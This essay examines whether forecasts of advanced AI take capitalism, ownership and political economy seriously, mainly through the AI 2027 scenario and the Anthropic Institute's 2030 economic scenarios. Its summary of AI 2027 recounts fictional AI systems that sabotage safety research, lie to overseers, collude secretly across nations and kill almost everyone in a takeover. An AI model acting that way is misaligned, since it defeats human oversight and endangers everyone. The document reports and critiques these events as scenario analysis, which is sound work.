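# Capitalism in forecasts of advanced AI: whether AI scenarios take economic institutions seriously

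## What it would mean for an AI forecast to include capitalism

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) try to predict what will happen to economies and governments once machines can do much of the work that people now do for pay. AI researchers, economists, civil servants, investors and political writers have all produced them. Critics often complain that these forecasts describe the machines in detail but barely describe the economic system. For example, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of AI on output, wages and unemployment up to 2030, but lists "political economy considerations" among the forces it leaves out.

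Every model leaves something out, and the modelers deserve credit for saying that theirs omits political economy. The omission matters only if including political economy would change the results, and judging that requires knowing what the term covers.

### Capitalism, institutions and political economy

Capitalism has no settled definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026), its usual features are private ownership of productive assets, wage labour, market exchange and production for profit, though each of these individually is very old. For judging forecasts, it is enough to define capitalism as an economy in which private owners hold most productive assets, most people live by wages, and investment follows expected profit. Capital means both the productive assets, such as factories, data centres and software, and the money people invest in them.

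The definition of capitalism matters more for AI than for most subjects, because two writers can agree on every fact about a fully automated future and still disagree about whether it is capitalist. Under full automation, machines can do all economically valuable work, including physical work. For Marx, capital exists only where there is wage labour, so an economy of privately owned robots and no employees would no longer be capitalist. For Hayek and Friedman, capitalism requires private property and free markets, so the same economy could still qualify.

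Economic institutions are the rules and bodies that govern production and exchange, such as property law, contracts, firms, taxes, central banks and unions. Political economy is the study of how economic interests and political power shape each other, including who can change the rules. *Political Economy of Institutions and Development* (Acemoglu, 2026), a lecture course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrates this with the South African colour bar. A 1911 law kept Africans out of certain mining occupations, and after 1926 the bar extended to the whole economy. It shielded skilled white workers from competition and lowered the pay of unskilled workers by adding to their number. It was very inefficient, yet it lasted until 1984, in a country where white people could vote and determine the law and black people could not.

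An economist of the 1950s could have modelled South African wages quite well by taking the colour bar as given. The model would have included an institution but no political economy, because the colour bar would have been an exogenous assumption, one that a model uses but does not explain. Standard growth theory makes many such assumptions. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) points out that people in the traditional growth models have secure property and trade in markets, but that differences in those institutions explain none of the differences in income in these models.

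AI forecasts can have the same gap, and it is harder to spot in a story than in an equation. A scenario may prominently feature a company, a president and a rival government, but they are only background if the company never has to satisfy an investor and the president never has to find tax revenue. A rough test is to replace the company with a public laboratory and see whether anything later in the story has to change.

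An author can at least state the assumption explicitly. In one scenario in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), people and AI systems accumulate physical capital side by side, with the AI systems taking a growing share of the economy and all the benefit of faster growth. People keep their own smaller economy as long as the AI systems respect human property rights. The scenario includes no reason why they would, but readers can see that the outcome depends on it.

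### Forecasts, scenarios and models

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, ideally with a date and a probability. A scenario is a detailed description of one possible future, and its author does not have to consider it the most likely one. An economic model is a set of equations for calculating results from assumptions, and economists often run the same model several times to produce different scenarios.

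The British Government Office for Science used a common scenario-writing method for *AI Scenarios 2030*. Its analysts chose six factors that were both influential and very uncertain, combined them in different ways, and wrote up five contrasting futures. *The Economics of Transformative AI* argues that this approach lets policymakers look for strategies that do reasonably well in all the futures instead of betting on one. Scenarios from a formal model have a narrower purpose. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how firms might combine human workers with AI agents, warns that its scenarios are outcomes of its assumptions, not empirical forecasts. Korinek and Jones's group attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

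Although a scenario need not be likely, readers can fairly object if its ending depends on an unstated assumption about ownership or government and an equally plausible assumption would reverse that ending. People who repeat the results also tend to leave out the disclaimers, so readers end up treating a scenario as a forecast whatever its author intended.

### Five questions to ask of a forecast

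1. Who owns the AI systems and receives the income? A data centre can earn the same amount for ten founders, a pension fund or a government, and the societies around it would look very different. The political scientists behind *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argue that AI's present training and computing needs have magnified the concentration of capital.

2. What do competition and investors push firms to do? A firm that would prefer to go slowly may lose its customers and its funding to one that does not. Competition also affects who keeps the gains. Rivals can force prices down towards cost, while a firm without rivals collects economic rent, which is income from controlling something scarce, beyond what is needed to keep it in use. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a future of the second kind, in which a few companies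 control much of the world's cognitive labour.

3. How does the state get its revenue and use its power? A government that lives on taxes on wages has a problem if wages shrink. New taxes are possible: Nevada already levies one on companies that match passengers with driverless cars, as Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*, note. They also cite evidence that Chinese police buy surveillance AI after episodes of unrest, and that the purchases make further unrest less likely.

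4. Which groups can bargain or resist? The law gives people de jure power, such as a vote. De facto power comes from what they can actually do: strike, lobby, bribe, take up arms. Acemoglu compares two presidents who fell out with their supreme courts. Juan Perón sought to impeach four of Argentina's five judges in 1946, and three lost their seats. Franklin Roosevelt, with big majorities in both houses, tried to retire the American judges who opposed him and had to back down. The formal rules were alike and the de facto power was not. For AI, Beraja and Yuchtman suggest that displaced professionals may press governments harder than displaced drivers would, because they have more of it.

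5. Can the rules themselves change, and through what? The means might be a court case, an election, a strike or a coup. They might also be slower, as when a group loses its income and then finds that nobody needs its consent.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson connect these questions in a loop. Political institutions and the distribution of wealth determine who has power now. Those with power choose the economic institutions, which determine how much the economy produces and who will be rich later. People who are already rich and powerful tend to stay that way, because they can use their wealth to gain influence and protect the rules that made them rich. They name new technology as one of the shocks that can break this loop. Their historical example is England, where Atlantic trade and changes in the land market enriched merchants and landowners until they were strong enough to limit the king's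 power.

A forecast does not have to answer all five questions. A narrow model of wages over four years can reasonably assume the constitution won't change. But if a forecast skips a question, its conclusion should hold under more than one answer to it. Economists acknowledge these gaps. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists income distribution and decision-making power among nine "Grand Challenges" that still need work.

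### The labour share, and what decides it

A standard measure of who receives national income is its division into the labour share, which goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to owners of capital. The labour share can also be calculated for part of the economy. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) defines it as a sector's labour compensation divided by its output, both in current dollars. On the Bureau's estimates, reported in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, the American share fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The year-on-year fall in that quarter was only 1.8 percent, so the share must have been near 54 percent in mid-2025. Most of the decline therefore happened before then, and recent AI cannot explain all of it.

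The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour determines whether capital's share of income rises as capital accumulates. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes one percent more expensive relative to capital. If it is above one, capital and labour are gross substitutes and the share rises, but if it is below one, they are gross complements and the share falls.

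For example, if an owner has ten lorries but only one driver, nine lorries stand idle. The driver is scarce and can ask for higher pay, while the average lorry earns very little. If the lorries drive themselves, each extra one brings in money even without a driver.

A small model puts numbers on this. Let output be

Y = (0.4K^r + 0.6L^r)^(1/r)

where K is capital, L is labour and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If markets are competitive and each factor earns what its last unit adds to output, the capital share is 0.4K^r / (0.4K^r + 0.6L^r). With K and L both at 1, that is 40 percent. Now keep labour at 1 and raise capital to 10.

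With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and K^r is 0.1, so the capital share is 0.04 / 0.64, or about 6 percent. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and K^r is the square root of 10, about 3.16, so the capital share is 1.26 / 1.86, or about 68 percent.

| | Start (K = 1) | K = 10, elasticity 0.5 | K = 10, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.48 |
| Capital share | 40% | 6% | 68% |
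| Total wages | 0.60 | 1.46 | 1.12 |
| Total income of capital owners | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.36 |

Wages rise in both cases. With an elasticity of 2 they nearly double, even as labour's share drops from 60 to 32 percent, so workers can become better off while their share of income falls. They still fall behind the owners of capital, which matters politically if wealth is a source of de facto power.

Most estimates for real economies put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below one, as *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* explains in discussing Thomas Piketty's work on inequality. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel accept that the two have been complements so far but argue that sufficiently advanced AI will make them substitutes. Past estimates cannot show whether this will happen, because they come from economies in which production required people.

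The equation also omits taxes, monopoly and who owns K. The 68 percent might go to a hundred families or to a public fund that pays every citizen a dividend, and the arithmetic would be the same. The elasticity helps to determine how much income goes to capital, and political economy begins with what happens to that income afterwards.

### Capitalism shaping AI, and AI changing capitalism

People who say that forecasts neglect capitalism may be making either of two claims, which need separate evidence. One is that economic institutions will shape how AI develops, including which systems get built, how fast and for whom. The other is that AI will change those institutions, perhaps until the economy is no longer capitalist.

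Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) makes the first claim. The essay contrasts American AI with that of Chinese developers, who give away smaller and cheaper models that can run on older chips, and with a Swiss effort by public research bodies and universities. If different systems produce different AI, then a forecaster who extends the trend of the American laboratories is assuming an economic system. The Chinese comparison is limited evidence, though, because American export controls restrict China's access to the best chips, and a chip shortage would push developers towards lean models under any economic system. The Swiss comparison is less affected by this problem.

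*AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) proposes a mechanism for the second claim. Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot. For example, the local manager of a café in a chain knows the neighbourhood's tastes. If the manager cannot pass that knowledge on, the chain does better to let the manager own the ovens, because an owner has more reason to keep learning. Once AI can record the knowledge and send it to headquarters, the chain no longer has that reason to leave ownership with the manager.

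A trade-off remains between coordination and autonomy. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort and α is the fraction of that value the manager could realise alone. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value by more than 60 percent to meet this condition. If α is zero, any gain is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms and more concentrated industries as a result, and they warn that political power may become centralised too. Inside Story reports that the economist Branko Milanovic includes decentralised coordination in his definition of capitalism, so these changes would bear on whether an economy still fits that definition.

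Such change can be less sweeping. Beraja and Yuchtman look at resources that AI has made valuable before anyone had settled who owns them, such as online text and the airspace over cities. They expect lawsuits and regulation to determine ownership. Private property survives in their account but needs new rules, and publishers and AI companies will want different ones. Carvalho describes a much larger change, explicitly presented as a tail risk, in which elites lose their reason to support public education or a basic income once production no longer depends on workers.

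Capitalism may drive the development of AI, and AI may change capitalism, but either can be true without the other. Profit-seeking firms might build every important AI system and leave property, wages and elections much as they are, while a state project with no investors might end wage labour. One could also lead to the other, if the owners of early systems grow rich enough to set the rules for later ones. Evidence that investors drive the AI laboratories today therefore doesn't show that capitalism will outlast what the laboratories build. A forecaster who expects machines to make property meaningless still has to explain who pays for the machines until then.

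## AI 2027: how companies, markets and governments behave in it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research. By the end of 2027 it has built a superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the group's material into a narrative. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story splits into two endings at a committee vote in October 2027.

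AI 2027 was meant as a forecast. When it came out in April 2025, its forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, though their median dates were somewhat later. Most critics have argued about the dates. The companies, investors and officials in the story have received less attention, although they make most of the decisions in it.

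### OpenBrain's money and its rivals, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, AI companies' revenues triple and OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion. Annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion, led by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind. It concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research because it wants to beat both them and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. In early 2026 several competitors match OpenBrain's public model. One of these rival models has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. OpenBrain responds by releasing a better model, and later in the year releases a version that costs a tenth as much.

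In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has $35 billion in revenue and $40 billion in computing costs in 2026, so it loses at least $5 billion before paying salaries. Someone has to cover that loss, but no investor in the story asks when the losses will end.

The stock market rises 30 percent in 2026. Junior software engineers struggle to find work, while people who can supervise teams of AI systems earn a great deal. In Washington, 10,000 people march against AI. The Department of Defense starts hiring OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, though its procurement process slows this down. The Chinese state goes much further, and in mid-2026 the country's leader begins to nationalise AI research. Chinese companies gradually pool their ideas, models and staff in a collective led by DeepCent.

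### Washington's growing involvement in 2027

At the start of 2027 OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-2, which it keeps for its own research. It shows the model to the government in February because it considers the executive branch the only body that could stop it. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that Congress and the courts could not because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. OpenBrain also stands to gain from good relations with the White House, which can cut red tape, override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors.

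A staff memo gives the president a range of options up to fully nationalising OpenBrain. His advisers, who are technology industry leaders, warn that a takeover would ruin what makes the company valuable, and he settles for stricter security terms in its defence contract. Chinese spies then steal Agent-2.

By July the trailing American companies see that they are losing and lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain. The president sides with OpenBrain. The company then releases Agent-3-mini, which is cheap to run and better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Employers almost stop hiring new programmers. 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain, and 25 percent approve. The government offers job training and unemployment insurance, and points to the booming stock market. By October AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only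 about one percentage point in a year.

That month a whistleblower leaks an internal memo warning that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be misaligned, meaning that training gave it goals its makers did not intend. The memo adds that Agent-4 may be sabotaging research that could expose this. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The administration also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs off when employees protest. The committee must decide whether to go on using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

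### Wealth and power in the two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own goals, and Agent-5 wins over officials by giving them excellent advice. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones in which regulators waive the usual rules and AI acts as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and displaced workers move to the zones for high salaries and shares. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month.

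Early investors become trillionaires, most other people live on a luxurious basic income, and the Dow Jones index passes one million. Private wealth keeps growing, but it gives its owners no control over the AI systems. The American and Chinese systems have made a secret deal, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and develop safer systems. The delay shrinks OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. To protect the remaining lead, the president closes the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The five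 companies' leaders cooperate in exchange for a place in the merged project. The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

By February 2028 OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion. American factories make about a million cars a month, and AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain can buy the factories it needs with a fraction of a percent of its shares; half a percent would be worth $50 billion. The owners are eager to sell or become partners because they expect huge profits.

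In this ending people survive and most have enough to live on, but inequality soars. Billionaires become trillionaires, and Manhattan penthouses become even less affordable for ordinary people. Almost all government revenue comes from taxing the AI companies, or perhaps from nationalising them. Even the richest people have less power than the few who control the AI systems.

An appendix to *AI 2027* says that this arrangement cannot last. Either the committee gives up its power to Congress and eventually to voters, or it uses AI to subvert democracy. The appendix treats both outcomes as plausible and says the committee's members would probably have settled the matter privately among themselves in 2028. The hopeful ending therefore does not specify whether the United States is still a democracy.

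### Which institutions matter to the plot

The plot of AI 2027 depends on two rivalries. OpenBrain automates its research and times its product releases to compete with other companies. The president protects OpenBrain because the United States is competing with China, which is also why much of the committee's debate is about a two-month lead.

Private ownership has much less effect. DeepCent leads a nationalised project, which is close to a public laboratory, yet it races as OpenBrain does and ends up with a misaligned AI in both endings. AI 2027 therefore implies that a public owner under the same pressure would be just as likely to lose control. Ownership matters more afterwards, because it determines who becomes a trillionaire.

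In AI 2027, investors provide money and ask for little in return. OpenBrain withholds its best systems from customers for months while its costs exceed its revenue, and nobody objects. The scenario has no creditors, although the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to a Bank of England study reported by Reuters.

Shareholders should matter most when the government closes five AGI projects. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that resistance from the chief executives would be a political and legal nightmare. They avoid this by having the executives accept token payments and not sue. But chief executives do not usually own the companies they run. Shareholders could sue over giving away data centres worth billions, and the American constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. It is also odd that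 investors value OpenBrain at $10 trillion three months after the president took its competitors' assets for almost nothing. They might think the government supports OpenBrain, but the scenario would need to explain why they expect that to last.

The account of taxes and welfare is even thinner. In both endings tax revenue grows as fast as the economy, nobody lobbies against the taxes, and politicians become unusually generous to people who have lost their jobs. The two passages are almost identical except for the name of the AI system advising the government, even though that system is loyal to its American masters in one ending and in the other is plotting to take over, which gives it a reason to keep people content. The welfare policy therefore seems not to depend on who holds power, which is surprising in a story about power.

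Some groups bargain successfully. OpenBrain's employees save their chief executive, and the leaders of the rival companies get seats in the merged project. Voters have a little influence. Both parties promise a basic income in 2028, and public pressure is one reason for the vote to slow down. Unions play no part, and courts decide nothing. Contract amendments and presidential orders change the rules, while Congress only holds hearings and provides some payments to displaced workers.

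A committee of ten then decides which ending follows. One changed vote would produce a tie, and two would reverse the decision. The same public anger precedes both endings, so it cannot explain why the committee votes differently in them. AI 2027 identifies the members only as company leaders and government officials. It does not say whether they hold OpenBrain shares, who can dismiss them or what they stand to lose from a pause, all of which would affect the vote.

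AI 2027 does include politics. Kokotajlo has said that the scenario depicts an incompetent government captured by corporate lobbyists. Its scenes of lobbying and buying off rivals are believable, but they cover a small circle of people in Washington and San Francisco.

### The argument that institutions are too slow

AI 2027 keeps that circle small because its intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems doing AI research) happens inside one company before the wider economy has changed much. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human coders, and the company's algorithms improve four times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. The multiplier reaches 10 in June and about 50 in September, and superintelligence follows in December.

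Outsiders see only older or weaker systems during most of this period. Mass unemployment, which might move Congress to act, comes after the abilities that cause it. By the time a court has heard a case or a legislature has passed a law, the company has a system that can outmanoeuvre both. If this is right, more detail about unions or tax policy would not change how the scenario ends.

The argument needs four premises:

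- AI can automate AI research before it automates most other work, and research then becomes many times faster even though the supply of chips does not.
- The company can pay for all this without selling its best systems.
- Nobody outside the company interrupts it in time.
- The resulting lead is large enough to overcome any later opposition.

*AI 2027* presents the speed of its scenario as very uncertain. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything over the course of 2027, but *AI 2027* says this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. At the slowest pace it would take about five years, which would include a presidential election, two elections to Congress and enough time for a lawsuit. Limited chips could cause such a delay. Even in the scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at about 50 times human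 speed improve algorithms only about 50 times as fast, because the company lacks the computing power to test all their ideas.

Some institutions can act quickly. Congress may take years, but investors can refuse to fund a company within days, and a judge can order a temporary halt almost as quickly. OpenBrain loses money, so it would be vulnerable if its funding stopped. If investors lost patience in 2026, they could prevent the intelligence explosion of 2027, or let a company with a profitable business to pay for its research take the lead. Ownership, contracts and laws also settle much of what happens during the explosion, because they determine which company reaches it first and who is in charge of that company.

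The third premise fits poorly with the scenario's own events, in which officials often act fast. The White House forms the Oversight Committee in the month of the leak, and the president absorbs five companies' projects soon afterwards. If only the executive branch can move this fast, most institutions become less important than they were and the president's friends, donors and advisers become more important, so a forecaster needs to know who has influence over that branch.

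### Two critics and the replies to them

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes the fourth premise. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to produce and defend stays roughly the same. He finds this inconsistent with a world that has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters, germicidal lamps and virus sensors. He estimates that such measures, together with faster testing and better immunity, could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. Even without guaranteeing survival, they might deter an AI from attacking by creating a good chance that the attack would partly fail.

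Buterin's defence can work only if local authorities control physical security independently of the leading AI, their systems withstand hacking, and people still hear from sources the AI does not control. He therefore favours open technology and public AI projects, and considers a single dominant AI a danger even if its makers believe it is aligned.

AI 2027 answers Buterin's argument in two ways. By the time of the attack, the strongest AI has captured governments and the media, so the people who would install the sensors take its advice. The second-strongest AI, China's, is also misaligned and joins the conspiracy. Buterin's argument is stronger if there are many capable systems with different owners, because a secret deal among twenty is harder to arrange than one between two.

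How many rivals are close to the leader depends partly on the speed of research. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, which is improving its algorithms at 25 times the normal rate. Those two months equal about four years of ordinary research, and a rival that far behind may be of little help in a crisis. If research were only twice as fast as normal, the same gap would equal four months. Theft and open publication also narrow the gap, as when China steals Agent-2. Buterin's objection is therefore weaker if AI 2027 is right about speed, and he accepts that it is more convincing on longer timelines.

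The blogger SE Gyges objects that AI 2027 describes AI replacing much of the white-collar workforce without an adequate account of how this would affect society. A defender of the scenario replied that widespread disorder would not have time to develop, because only about four months separate the release of Agent-3-mini from the government's decision about Agent-4. The defender granted that the social effects could matter more in a slower takeoff.

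The employment figures give Gyges some support. If remote jobs were a fifth of all jobs, a quarter of them would be 5 percent of employment, but unemployment in the scenario rises by one percentage point. If AI took those jobs from people who held them, about four in five would have had to find other work or stop looking for it within months. That might happen in a boom, but it would be a remarkable adjustment, and AI 2027 mentions it only in a footnote.

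Gyges also says the story resembles an OpenAI business plan, because the government closes the leading company's competitors and lets that company absorb their staff and equipment. The defender replied that the projects merge and that rival leaders share control. The authors say they are predicting these events and hope they will not happen. Their motives do not settle whether the forecast is accurate, but Gyges is right that it assumes a particular business environment, with one clear leader, a few close followers and computing power as the main advantage.

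### Washington and the AI companies in late 2026

Some of the scenario has held up well. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander credits it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026, though he co-wrote the scenario and is not a neutral judge. The scenario's account of government and industry has a more mixed record.

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the title does not imply that anyone had built a system like OpenBrain's. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety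 teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

The Accord came earlier than formal oversight does in the scenario, where the government's main step in 2026 is a defence contract and oversight begins only after the leak of October 2027. It also covers six companies, while the fictional White House deals mainly with one. But the Accord rests on promises, whereas the scenario's Oversight Committee can stop the use of a model by majority vote. The scenario anticipated that the president would deal with the companies directly and that Congress would matter less. It also got the president's reasoning about right. In early November 2026, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China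 (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

The scenario was less accurate about Chinese companies as competitors. By late 2026 in the story, DeepCent is absorbing China's best researchers into a state project, and no American business in the story buys anything from it. In reality, American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models in large numbers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. Startups and large companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough, and the report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk that would take years to undo. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and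 to build up American open models.

Cheap substitutes limit what a leading company can charge. If enough customers decide that a free model will do, a company like OpenBrain earns less from its older products and depends more on investors, who the scenario assumes will stay patient. This might slow the race, or it might speed it up, because only a clearly better model could still command a high price and every company would have to hurry to build the next one. The House report cannot show which effect is larger. Either way, price competition would affect the race, whereas in the scenario open-weight models appear briefly in early 2026 and have no further influence.

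Widely available models are also relevant to Buterin's objection because they spread capable AI among many owners, as he recommends. But running them requires chips and electricity, and a company that does not release its best systems may still be far ahead.

### The authors' revisions and their new scenario

AI 2027's authors have kept revising their dates. In July 2025 they made their median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder a year and a half later, but still treated 2027 as a serious possibility. Their organisation, AI Futures Project, published further updates in April and August 2026. The August update, whose title includes "Uplift and Revenue", adds methods for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

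A later takeoff would not refute the argument about speed. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) says its events would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how fast AI improves once the takeoff begins than on when it begins. But a later start would give governments more years to prepare and make investors wait longer for a return.

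In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's newest scenario, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario describes what the group thinks should happen, so it is not evidence that the group now expects a delay. Even with the delay, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, so a government that taxes wages has very little to tax. The plan also requires states to restrain some of the world's most valuable companies before the takeoff starts, while those companies still have time to lobby, sue and move their money.

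## The Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030: an economic model without politics

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute published scenarios for how AI could affect American output, wages and jobs by 2030. The institute belongs to Anthropic, one of the companies whose products the scenarios are about. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory calculate these effects with equations, and their scenarios include no named companies and hardly any government. AI 2027 covers much the same period through a story about a few companies and two governments. Korinek and colleagues name it among the benchmarks for their most extreme scenario.

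### How the model works

The model divides the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Firms give each piece of work to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper, so one contract may go to AI while the next goes to a lawyer.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If contract reviews become 10 percent cheaper relative to other work, firms buy only about 5 percent more of them relative to that work, because extra reviews cannot make up for a shortage of court appearances. Spending therefore shifts towards the tasks that machines have not made cheap, which helps the people who do them. Capital's share of income can still rise, because when AI takes over whole tasks, the income from them goes to the machines' owners instead of to workers.

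Machines need capital, which the model supplies along a fixed schedule:

Δ ln K = 3 Δ ln r

Here K is the capital stock, r is the rent that capital earns, and Δ ln is the logarithmic difference from an economy without AI. For each 1 percent rise in the rent, the capital stock grows by about 3 percent. The model uses this equation in place of savers, banks and builders. If investors supplied unlimited capital at the old return, competition from new machines would push the rent back down and workers would receive all the productivity gains. Because investors in the model supply more capital only at a higher return, capital owners keep part of the gains.

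The productivity gain is roughly the product of the labour share, the fraction of tasks AI can affect, how often firms use AI for those tasks, and the saving on each use. In the middle scenario that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more because the capital stock grows too.

In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. When demand for these workers falls, their pay closes only half the gap to its new market level each year, and firms lay people off in the meantime. Those people must look for work elsewhere, and changing occupations, for example from software engineer to electrician, takes time.

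AI also speeds up research, but only slightly. The government spends a given share of GDP on research and pays for it with the model's only tax, a lump sum that is the same however much people earn. A larger GDP means a larger research budget, but new ideas get harder to find, and even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is just 0.6 percent higher by 2030. In AI 2027, AI makes algorithmic research about 50 times faster within a year. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Korinek and colleagues include any self-improvement by AI in their assumptions about how capable it becomes, rather than explaining it with their research equation.

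### Three scenarios and a survey

The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it and how disruptive it is. In the modest scenario, half of AI use replaces workers, and one new human task appears for every two that AI automates. In the extreme scenario, 90 percent of AI use replaces workers and no new human tasks appear. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2 percent a year, with a labour share of 60 percent and unemployment of 3.8 percent.

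| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
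| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Total wages, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Unemployment of 11.9 percent would exceed the peak of just under 10 percent after the global financial crisis. Wages outside cognitive work rise because demand for construction and repairs grows as the economy gets richer, and the model has no robots to do that work.

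The polling company Morning Consult also surveyed 10,980 American adults for the project in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but thought people would use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. Respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment. Instead, Korinek and colleagues ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median results were GDP 8.6 percent higher and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The survey had no questions about ownership, taxes or government, so the agreement covers only technology and jobs.

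### Who gets the money in the extreme scenario

Suppose the economy without AI would produce 100 in 2030, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. In the extreme scenario it produces 132.4. Workers receive 45.2 percent of that, still about 60, and owners receive about 72.6, so nearly all of the gain goes to capital.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, welcomed this calculation as a case in which labour's share falls but its income does not. But total wages stay level only because of the number chosen for how strongly the supply of capital responds to rent. Korinek and colleagues say that they have not measured this number, and they rerun the scenario with others. If the capital stock rises by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in rent, GDP is 21.3 percent higher than without AI and the labour share is 41.2 percent, which makes total wages about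 17 percent lower. If capital is unlimited at the old return, the same arithmetic makes total wages about 17 percent higher. Whether AI raises or lowers workers' total income in this scenario therefore depends on how easily the country can add data centres and other equipment.

Within the total, cognitive workers lose 31 percent of their combined pay. They would have earned about 37 of the 60, so they lose 11.6, while workers in other occupations gain nearly as much. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would make up the loss. They acknowledge that no transfer this large has ever followed a technological change, and they describe the economy's gain as almost three times the loss.

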